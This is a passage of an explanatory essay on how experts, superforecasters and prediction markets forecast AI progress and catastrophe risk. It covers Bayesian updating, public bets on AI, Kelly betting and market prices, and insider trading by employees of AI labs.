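Scoring only the AI questions would not solve the problem, because they measure how fast AI improves. A superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% might see a 20% chance of fast AI progress and an 80% chance of slow progress, with a risk of 1.1% if progress is fast and 0.2% if it is slow. An expert who puts the risk at 3% might give fast and slow progress equal chances, with risks of 4.5% and 1.5%.

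Both then see the test results and agree that they were three times as likely if progress is fast than if it is not. The superforecaster's probability of fast progress rises from 20% to 43%, and the expert's rises from 50% to 75%. Their estimates of extinction rise to 0.59% and 3.75%. Although both interpreted the results the same way, their estimates of extinction are half a percentage point further apart than before. Even if both became certain of fast progress, their estimates would be 1.1% and 4.5%, because they disagree about how likely fast progress is to lead to extinction.

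Forecasters with a good record on AI capabilities may not be as good at predicting AI's consequences. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of the technical predictions held up, including one about chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves, but most of those about politics and culture did not. Predicting an AI catastrophe requires both kinds of forecasting, because a catastrophe would depend on governments and companies as well as the technology.

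One of the tournament questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, if he doesn't.

### A panel that answers every month

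The 2022 tournament ended before any of these results arrived. LEAP, the expert panel that began in 2025, is better for tracking changes of mind because FRI planned to survey the same people every month for at least three years and repeat some questions annually.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that began with 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel has no teams and no prizes for persuading an opponent. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those FRI invited. Giving experts with these ties less weight did not meaningfully change the overall results.

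Most of an expert's pay is for taking part. FRI offers experts $2,000 a year for completing every survey, or about $167 each. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, which works out at $227 an hour. Superforecasters get half as much per survey and spend about twice as long, so they earn around $56 an hour. (The timer stops when people leave the page to look something up, so the true rates are lower.)

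FRI also pays for accuracy, awarding prizes using proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score for probabilities, and gives separate prizes for well-argued reasons. When no reliable data exist, it plans to ask the panel on the resolution date for its best estimate of the outcome and to score the earlier forecasts against that estimate. Panelists with inside information can skip a question. FRI offers all the experts the same kind of prizes, so LEAP, like the 2022 tournament, cannot show how they would have answered without them.

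### The same question nine months later

In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, FRI repeated a question for the first time. The question is how much AI will have affected society by 2040, measured on a scale that the writer Nate Silver modeled on earthquake magnitudes. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, the highest, is for events like the rise of humans. People assign a probability to each level from 5 to 10, which gives each person an expected level.

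The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers, including those of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times:

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

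The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Both groups rose, but the superforecasters, who had started lower, rose more. Their rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that superforecasters refuse to respond to news about AI. The public barely moved, so the gap between the public and the experts widened from 0.68 levels to 0.81.

Most individual changes were small. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If those shares apply to the 264, about 40 people made large moves up and about 29 down. Some of this is probably noise, since people placing AI on an unfamiliar scale may answer differently on different days. But noise alone should move about as many people up as down, and it would not obviously raise superforecasters' answers twice as much as experts'.

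The clearest narrowing between experts and superforecasters came on a question that FRI never scores, so payment for accuracy can't have rewarded the shift. Murphy and colleagues told participants that the question is inherently subjective, asked for their true beliefs, and offered ten $200 prizes for giving thoughtful reasons. The panel's other questions or nine months of headlines might have led people to follow AI more closely. Participants can also read the panel's published results, so some superforecasters may have moved toward the experts' forecasts.

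Silver's scale measures the size of an impact, whether good or bad, so someone could move from level 7 to level 9 and become less worried. Curing most diseases and killing most people would both score very high on it. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years.

The survey asked experts about a METR benchmark that measures the longest software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. That increase was more than four-fifths of what the median expert had predicted for the rest of the year.

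### What the panel says about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about risk directly. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, according to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These estimates depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. The medians were 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 assuming slow progress up to 2030, and 1% and 5% assuming rapid progress. Experts also attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

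In 2022 the median AI expert gave a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2050. Both studies defined a catastrophe by the same death toll, but the drop from 5% to 2% in the 2050 estimate could come entirely from who answered. The 2022 figures came from about 30 AI specialists, in a tournament that had recruited people who studied existential risk. The 2026 panel includes economists and many others whom FRI chose for their prominence in research, industry or policy. To measure whether experts changed their minds, FRI would have to put the 2026 question to the same panelists again, or to the specialists from 2022.

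On the speed of progress, at least, superforecasters no longer look much more doubtful than experts. In the eighth survey the median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The median superforecaster also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years before the median expert did. (Like the 23% figure for rapid progress, the AGI answers are predictions of the panel's opinion.)

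### Disagreement about pace and about effects

If two people agree on how fast AI will improve but disagree about what it will do, more results from AI tests won't bring them much closer. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in forecasts of the US economy by economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual growth of 2.5%. If progress were rapid, with AI surpassing people at many physical and cognitive tasks, the experts expected growth of around 4%. They also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with about half of that fall due to AI.

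The experts disagreed widely around these numbers. To find out why, Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition, which splits the spread in a set of forecasts by source. They found that most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Two economists, Ana and Ben, both expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. Ana gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 3% growth if it comes, so her forecast is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.2%. Ben gives it a 40% chance and expects 8% growth, so his forecast is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 2% = 4.4%, which is 2.2 percentage points higher. If Ben adopted Ana's view of the pace, his forecast would fall to 3.2%, still 1 point above hers. If he instead adopted only her view of the effects, his forecast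 would fall to 2.4%, 0.2 points above hers.

Another decomposition, by Murphy and colleagues, separates disagreement from doubt. The experts gave ranges as well as single numbers on many LEAP questions, which makes it possible to write

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Across the questions, 49% of the variance in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. For the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the combined forecasts have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of the variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty. If the experts agreed on an average forecast but stayed as unsure as they are now, the standard deviation would fall only to √0.53 × 22, or about 16 points.

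Nobody has published the same breakdown for extinction. The survey after the 2022 tournament suggests that disagreement about pace and other disagreements contribute more evenly there, since assuming transformative AI removed about half of the gap between the groups on a multiplicative scale. Even so, results about the pace of AI progress can close only part of the gap, because the groups disagree about more than pace.

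### The 10% forecast and the Navier–Stokes proof

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. In its second survey, in August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one of them or substantially help solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. On Metaculus, 17 forecasters answered a stricter question, which required AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. Their median date was December 2035.

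On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The open question was whether a smooth fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and it satisfies two of the four versions of the problem that the Clay Mathematics Institute would accept, as NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* explains.

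AI did something that the median expert had given a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and did it with more than a year to spare. A quarter of the experts had given 3% or less, and another quarter had given 20% or more. If they had all been forecasting what AI could do, the result would favor a 20% forecast over a 3% forecast by almost 7 to 1.

Many of the forecasters were partly predicting when the Clay Institute would recognize a solution. Its rules require a published solution, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule. For 2030, when the rule mattered less, he gave 40%, about twice the panel's median. His low forecast for 2027 did not mean he thought AI was weak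 at mathematics.

The question could still resolve as "No" for 2027. It requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution with substantial help from AI. If the institute waits until it can award the prize, the report can't come before September 2028. The institute took seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier, and a similar delay would also rule out 2030. If the question resolves as "No" for 2027, an expert who foresaw the proof and said 50% would lose 0.25 Brier points. An expert who said 2% because they thought AI could never do such a thing would lose only 0.0004 and win the forecasting prize.

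The forecasters' written reasons are more useful here than their numbers. Some experts with low forecasts cited the waiting period, and the proof gives them little reason to change their minds. Others have much more to reconsider because they argued that existing kinds of AI could only apply known techniques, or that Millennium problems would need entirely new architectures. One of them quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

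How much experts should change their minds depends on the probabilities they would have given beforehand. An expert might have been 80% sure that current AI has such a limit, and thought a proof by 2027 was only 1% likely if the limit is real and 20% likely if it isn't. The proof should then move her odds from 4:1 in favor of the limit to 4:20, or about 17%. If she still says 70% when FRI next asks, she will need a good explanation, such as evidence that OpenAI's system was a new kind of architecture after all.

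### How experts explain a failed forecast

Philip Tetlock's research for *Expert Political Judgment* tested whether experts make changes like this. Before an outcome was known, he asked specialists how likely it would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was correct. He called these reputational bets, because the two numbers commit an expert to a particular change of mind. Later he asked the specialists how confident they were in their view.

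Experts whose predictions came true generally became more confident. Those whose predictions failed often changed their minds much less than their own earlier estimates implied they should. The shortfall was largest among the people Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. The people he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, came closer to changing their minds as much as their estimates implied. Experts also tended to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

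Tetlock collected the explanations that the losers gave. Besides saying that the event almost happened or would happen later, they said that:

- the conditions for the forecast had never been met
- a shock from outside their field had upset everything
- unlikely things sometimes happen
- politics is too chaotic to predict
- they had made the right mistake, because the opposite error would have been more dangerous

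For example, some specialists who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union pointed out that the coup of August 1991 might have succeeded.

Any of these explanations may be true, and Tetlock did not treat them all as dishonest. But the experts applied them unevenly, which revealed their bias. Those whose forecasts failed said they had nearly been right, while those whose forecasts succeeded seldom mentioned how close they had come to being wrong.

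People who forecast AI can use all of these explanations. A skeptic who gave the Navier–Stokes proof a 10% chance can say that one in ten such events should happen. That is a fair reply to one surprise, but it gets weaker with each new surprise in the same direction, and the four AI tests from the 2022 tournament had already produced surprises in that direction. People who expect a catastrophe can say it was better to warn too much than too little.

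Many experts who gave high forecasts for the Millennium problems relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one and might do so within a year and a half. OpenAI produced the proof 20 months after that statement. The experts were right that AI would solve one of the problems, but the evidence they had cited was wrong. If they now treat the result as a complete vindication, they are doing what Tetlock's forecasters did when they turned out to be right.

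### Public bets on AI progress

A public bet makes some excuses harder to use, since both sides have to agree on the terms in advance. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects more sudden jumps. After a long debate in 2021, they looked for events to which they gave different odds. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

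AI reached that level in July 2025, which favors Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1. An observer who had thought the two views equally likely should therefore have moved to about 67% for Yudkowsky's. Without a gold, the evidence would have favored Christiano by only 0.92 / 0.84, or 1.1 to 1. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and the systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both failed to solve it. Each man could point to a result in his favor, and neither had to abandon his theory over one event he had considered unlikely but possible.

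This bet is also little evidence of whether AI is dangerous, since both men take the danger seriously and were betting on how AI progresses. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts had given the outcome almost the same probability as Christiano did.

Bryan Caplan's experience better shows how a skeptic of AI doom responds to a surprise. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his economics midterm, Caplan bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Caplan accepted the result, writing that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. But he kept betting against the end of the world, including in a 2026 wager with Greg Colbourn. This is consistent with changing his mind about what AI could do, because he never thought that capable AI would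 mean doom.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI, made a bet at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If he loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Leaving aside any publicity, these odds make sense for Brundage only if he is more than 20/22, or about 91%, sure of winning.

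The bet has about a year left, and a panel of judges will decide it. One task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Brundage's chances on this task look good, since an OpenAI model did it for the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another task is to make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help, and the judges will have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts. Two more tasks ask for books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and judging them depends heavily on taste. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, Brundage will have to win every other task, including reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.

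## How market prices can converge while traders keep their views

The bet between Marcus and Brundage will pay out once. In a prediction market, the same people can bet repeatedly, and the price can become more accurate even if none of them changes their mind. Each outcome moves money from the traders who were wrong to those who were right, and traders with more money have more influence on the next price.

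### Money moves to the traders who were right

How much influence they gain depends on how they bet. A Kelly bettor stakes the share of her money that makes it grow fastest over a long series of bets. If a contract costs m dollars and pays $1 when an event happens, and she gives the event a probability p that is higher than m, that share is

(p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is lower than m, she stakes (m − p) / m of her money against the event. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that when everyone bets this way, the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each has.

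Suppose Nora and Omar have $100 each. Nora thinks an event is 80% likely and Omar thinks it is 20% likely, so the price is 50%. Nora stakes (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60% of her money, on the event, and Omar stakes 60% of his against it. If the event happens, Nora wins Omar's $60. The price of another event of the same kind is then

(160 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2) / 200 = 68%

| | Nora's money | Omar's money | Price of the next contract |
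|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| After the event happens once | $160 | $40 | 68% |
| After it happens twice | $188 | $12 | 76% |

Nora still believes 80% and Omar still believes 20%. Someone who watched only the price could easily conclude that Omar was coming around.

The price moves as a single Bayesian's opinion would if that person began with even odds on which trader was right. The first event would bring the odds to 4 to 1 for Nora and the second to 16 to 1, which match her 80% and 94% shares of the money. Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that, whatever happens, the market's total log score is at most ln(1/w) worse than the best trader's, where w is that trader's starting share of the money. For Nora and Omar this is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many times they bet. But the price can't go above 80%, the highest belief in the market, even if such events happen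 95% of the time.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors, each with a random, fixed belief about an event that happened half the time. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the event's frequency so far. In *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm*, Gonzalez-Hernandez, Marino and colleagues (2023) instead simulated scientists who move toward the top earner's beliefs when their own rewards fall behind. These scientists also approached the truth, provided that rewards mattered enough to them and their bias was not too strong. So a group can approach the truth either with every belief fixed or because its members move toward the beliefs that earn the most. To learn which is happening among real traders, researchers have to ask them what they believe, as Cerf and colleagues did with people who bet on the climate.

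Real traders can also bring in new money. If Omar topped up his $12 to $100 after his second loss, the price would fall from 76% to 59%, although he had learned nothing and nothing had happened in the world.

### Why the price stalls on AI catastrophe

The transfer of money between traders requires known outcomes, preferably many of the same kind. In a market on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a skeptic who believes 1% and a concerned trader who believes 25% would set a price of 13% if they had $100 each. No money changes hands until the contract pays out, so the price stays at 13% unless one of them changes their mind or the amount of money in the market changes. If another trader who believes 25% arrives with $200, the price rises to 19% without any new evidence.

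Even learning the outcome would not move the price much. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, the skeptic will have $114 and the concerned trader $86, and they would price a similar contract for the next century at 11%. This example ignores the long wait for payment and the problem of collecting after extinction, which would keep most sensible people from buying the contract.

Shorter AI questions do pay out, and a trader who wins on them will have more money to bet on the long-range ones, but it is doubtful that this improves the long-range price. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions that had resolved was almost unrelated to people's estimates of extinction risk, so giving the winners extra weight would probably have done little to move a market price toward either side.

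### What a trader can learn from a price

Nora and Omar treat the price only as an offer. A more thoughtful trader would also treat it as evidence, since other people may know things she doesn't. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who stakes only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is

λ × her own belief + (1 − λ) × the price

Suppose Nora starts out believing 80% and the market price is 50%. If she stakes half the Kelly amount, she bets like someone who believes 65% and stakes the full Kelly amount. She may have moved to 65% out of respect for the market, or she may still believe 80% and dislike risk, and her bets look the same either way. Deferring to the crowd is often wise. In an online contest to predict sports results, the simple average of all the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

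Deference should lead to full agreement under the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem, which are that two people have the same priors and that their probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

Suppose Mara and Joel both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that some AI system is dangerous, and each runs a separate test. A bad result triples the odds of danger and a good result divides them by three. Mara gets a bad result and moves to 25%, while Joel gets a good one and moves to 3.6%. When they tell each other their new probabilities, each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel, so both return to 10%.

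Now suppose that Mara started at 50% and Joel at 1%, and each knows where the other started. After the tests, she is at 75% and he is at 0.3%. They compare numbers, work out each other's results and return to 50% and 1%. They are still 49 points apart, even though they have pooled all their evidence and neither has made a mistake.

A skeptic who sees a price of 13% on AI catastrophe is in Joel's position. If he thinks the other traders have read the same arguments he has and simply started from higher priors, the price gives him no reason to change his estimate. But if the price rises from 13% to 20% in a day and he can rule out a rich new trader as the cause, somebody has probably learned something. The odds implied by the price have risen by a factor of about 1.7. If he trusts the traders' reading of the news, he should multiply his own odds by the same factor, raising his probability from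 1% to 1.7%.

Whether rational people may start from different priors is disputed. Economists who follow John Harsanyi hold that people with the same information should have the same probabilities, so any difference must come from something one person knows and the other doesn't. On that view, Mara and Joel should ask where their 50% and 1% came from, and they might find more evidence to share. The skeptics and concerned participants in the 2023 study did much of this for eight weeks, but most of the gap between them remained. Either they still had relevant experience they couldn't put into words, or their priors differed.

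According to a related result, the no-trade theorem, if everyone is rational and shares a prior, a trader who is offered a bet should decline it because the other person may know something the trader doesn't. Markets are busy anyway, so at least some traders must have different priors, overrate their own judgment, or bet for other reasons, such as fun.

### Google employees bet on Google

AI experts who trade on AI would be betting on their own field, and often on their own work. The best evidence on how professionals do this comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials conglomerate it calls Firm X. The markets were fairly accurate, and at all three companies they improved on expert forecasts. The most notable flaw was optimism at Google.

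The detailed estimates are in an earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), *Corporate Prediction Markets*. Between April 2005 and September 2007, 1,465 Google employees used play money to bet on things like how many people would use Gmail and whether projects would finish on time. At the end of each quarter, they could exchange their winnings for tickets in a raffle with $10,000 in prizes, or $25 to $100 per active trader.

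Other things being equal, a contract that paid $1 if Google got the best possible outcome cost about 10 cents too much. This overpricing fell from about 21 cents at the start of the period to essentially nothing by the end. By topic, it was largest, at 24 cents, for projects finishing on time, which employees could influence. Google's traders were, if anything, too pessimistic about outside news. Firm X's markets covered only outside events, such as unemployment and commodity prices, and had no general optimistic bias.

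Some of the optimism may have been strategic, since employees could make their projects look healthy by betting on them. Some of it looks more like mood, because contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 cents more when Google's share price rose 2%, and the effect disappeared within days. Project members and their friends bet on success more than other employees did. Programmers, who probably understood the work but didn't all have a stake in it, earned higher returns than their colleagues. If AI labs are similar, the best judge of whether a safety project will succeed may be an engineer who works near the project but not on it.

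Google gave everyone the same amount of play money at the start of each quarter, so traders could not carry their winnings forward. The optimism must therefore have disappeared because of changes in who traded, how much, and in which direction, rather than because winners grew rich, as Nora did. Cowgill and Zitzewitz credit both traders learning and traders leaving. Traders with good past results tended to bet against the optimistic outcomes, and they were more likely to come back. Only about a third of traders returned the following quarter, so the mix of traders could change a lot.

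The evidence that individual traders became less optimistic is weaker. People who had traded more avoided some other pricing mistakes but were not measurably less optimistic than those who had traded little. Recently hired employees were more optimistic than longer-serving ones, which suggests that people learn how often deadlines slip, though they may learn it from missed deadlines rather than lost bets.

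A manager at Firm X said that people are overconfident and "fail to think probabilistically", and he believed that the firm's market changed how they think. He may be right about his team, but we can't confirm it from the prices, because the market was well calibrated from the beginning.

### Who bets on AI, and with what

Four websites host many of the public forecasts about AI, and they offer different rewards. Metaculus gives reputation points and runs some tournaments with cash prizes. Manifold uses play money. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, and people trade tens of billions of dollars a month on them, according to Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*. That total covers every subject, so it doesn't show how much people stake on AI.

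Markets about AI products have become common on Polymarket and Kalshi, The Information reports. Traders have bet on the release of GPT-5 and on whether Sam Altman would return as OpenAI's chief executive after the board removed him in November 2023. These questions suit a market because they resolve soon and winners can collect their money, but people can learn very little from them about the risk of catastrophe. For long-range questions, people mostly have to look at sites like Metaculus, where forecasters lose no money for being wrong and the number of participants can be small. Only 17 people answered its question about the Millennium problems.

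Each platform also attracts different people. Parisi notes that Kalshi and Polymarket are most popular with young men. In the summer of 2022, the Metaculus forecast for a global catastrophe by 2100 was 30%, according to Astral Codex Ten, while the superforecasters in that year's tournament gave 9% on a very similar question. Both groups took forecasting seriously and were working before ChatGPT came out. Alexander guesses that Metaculus is especially popular with people from the rationalist community, many of whom worry about existential risk.

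Worry about AI can explain only a small part of that difference. Metaculus put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 6%, about four percentage points above the superforecasters' median, while the two crowds were 21 points apart on catastrophes of all kinds. These figures do not add up exactly, but Metaculus users must also have been considerably more worried about pandemics, wars or other dangers. Metaculus may attract people with a general interest in the end of the world, or the two sites may have worded the question or combined the answers differently.

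By the summer of 2023, the Metaculus forecasts had risen to 38% for any catastrophe and 15% for one caused by AI. Some users surely changed their minds after ChatGPT came out. But ChatGPT also made many more people interested in AI, and if worried newcomers joined the site, the forecast would have risen even if every existing user had kept the same view. For example, if 100 existing users average 6% and 60 newcomers average 30%, the average of all 160 is 15%.

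### Insiders and the rules against them

The people who know most about unreleased AI models work at the labs, and their employers increasingly forbid them to bet on what they know. OpenAI fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to its CEO of Applications, Fidji Simo, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI had recently updated its policy to ban such bets explicitly. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses in early 2026 and found that few had explicit rules about them (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). OpenAI's ban concerns confidential information, so it doesn't stop employees from betting on AI in general, but someone who works on a model every day would struggle to prove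 that her bet relied only on public knowledge.

The fired employee may not have been the only insider betting on OpenAI events. The analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts around such events, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). One new account made more than $16,000 by betting on Altman's return and then stopped trading. Thirteen other new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. Nobody has shown that OpenAI staff owned these accounts, and a well-connected outsider or a lucky guesser could have placed some of the bets.

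Prosecutors went further in a case at Google, charging a software engineer in May 2026 with using confidential data to bet on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). They allege that he risked about $2.75 million over seven weeks and made a profit of about $1.2 million. The bets were on which people would top Google's list of the year's searches, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026), so the case does not involve AI models. Google called such betting a serious breach of its policies. The engineer asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

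His chances may have worsened since. In October, a federal court in the same district allowed the case to proceed against a soldier who allegedly used classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Commodity Exchange Act covers trading on misappropriated information, but left for trial the question of whether the contracts fall under the parts of the law that govern swaps.

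Insiders make prices more accurate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose traders with $200 between them think there is a 50% chance that a lab will release a model this week, and an employee with $50 knows that it will. As a Kelly bettor, she stakes all her money, and the price rises to (200 × 0.5 + 50 × 1) / 250, or 60%. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information for this reason and have described insiders' bets as a "signal". But the other traders lose money to insiders, and they may stop trading if this keeps happening.

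How much information the public loses when a market bans insiders depends on the question. Lab staff know far more than outsiders about next month's release, and perhaps about whether an unreleased model has shown dangerous abilities. They have less of an advantage in predicting whether humans will go extinct by 2100, and they disagree with one another about it.

An AI company could avoid the problem with an internal market, where employees can use what they know without leaking it. Google ran one, but left out the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because the forecasts could have become inside information. Managers may also dislike the forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management asked for internal markets to be shut down or limited after they had forecast trouble with projects, one of which became a well-known debacle.
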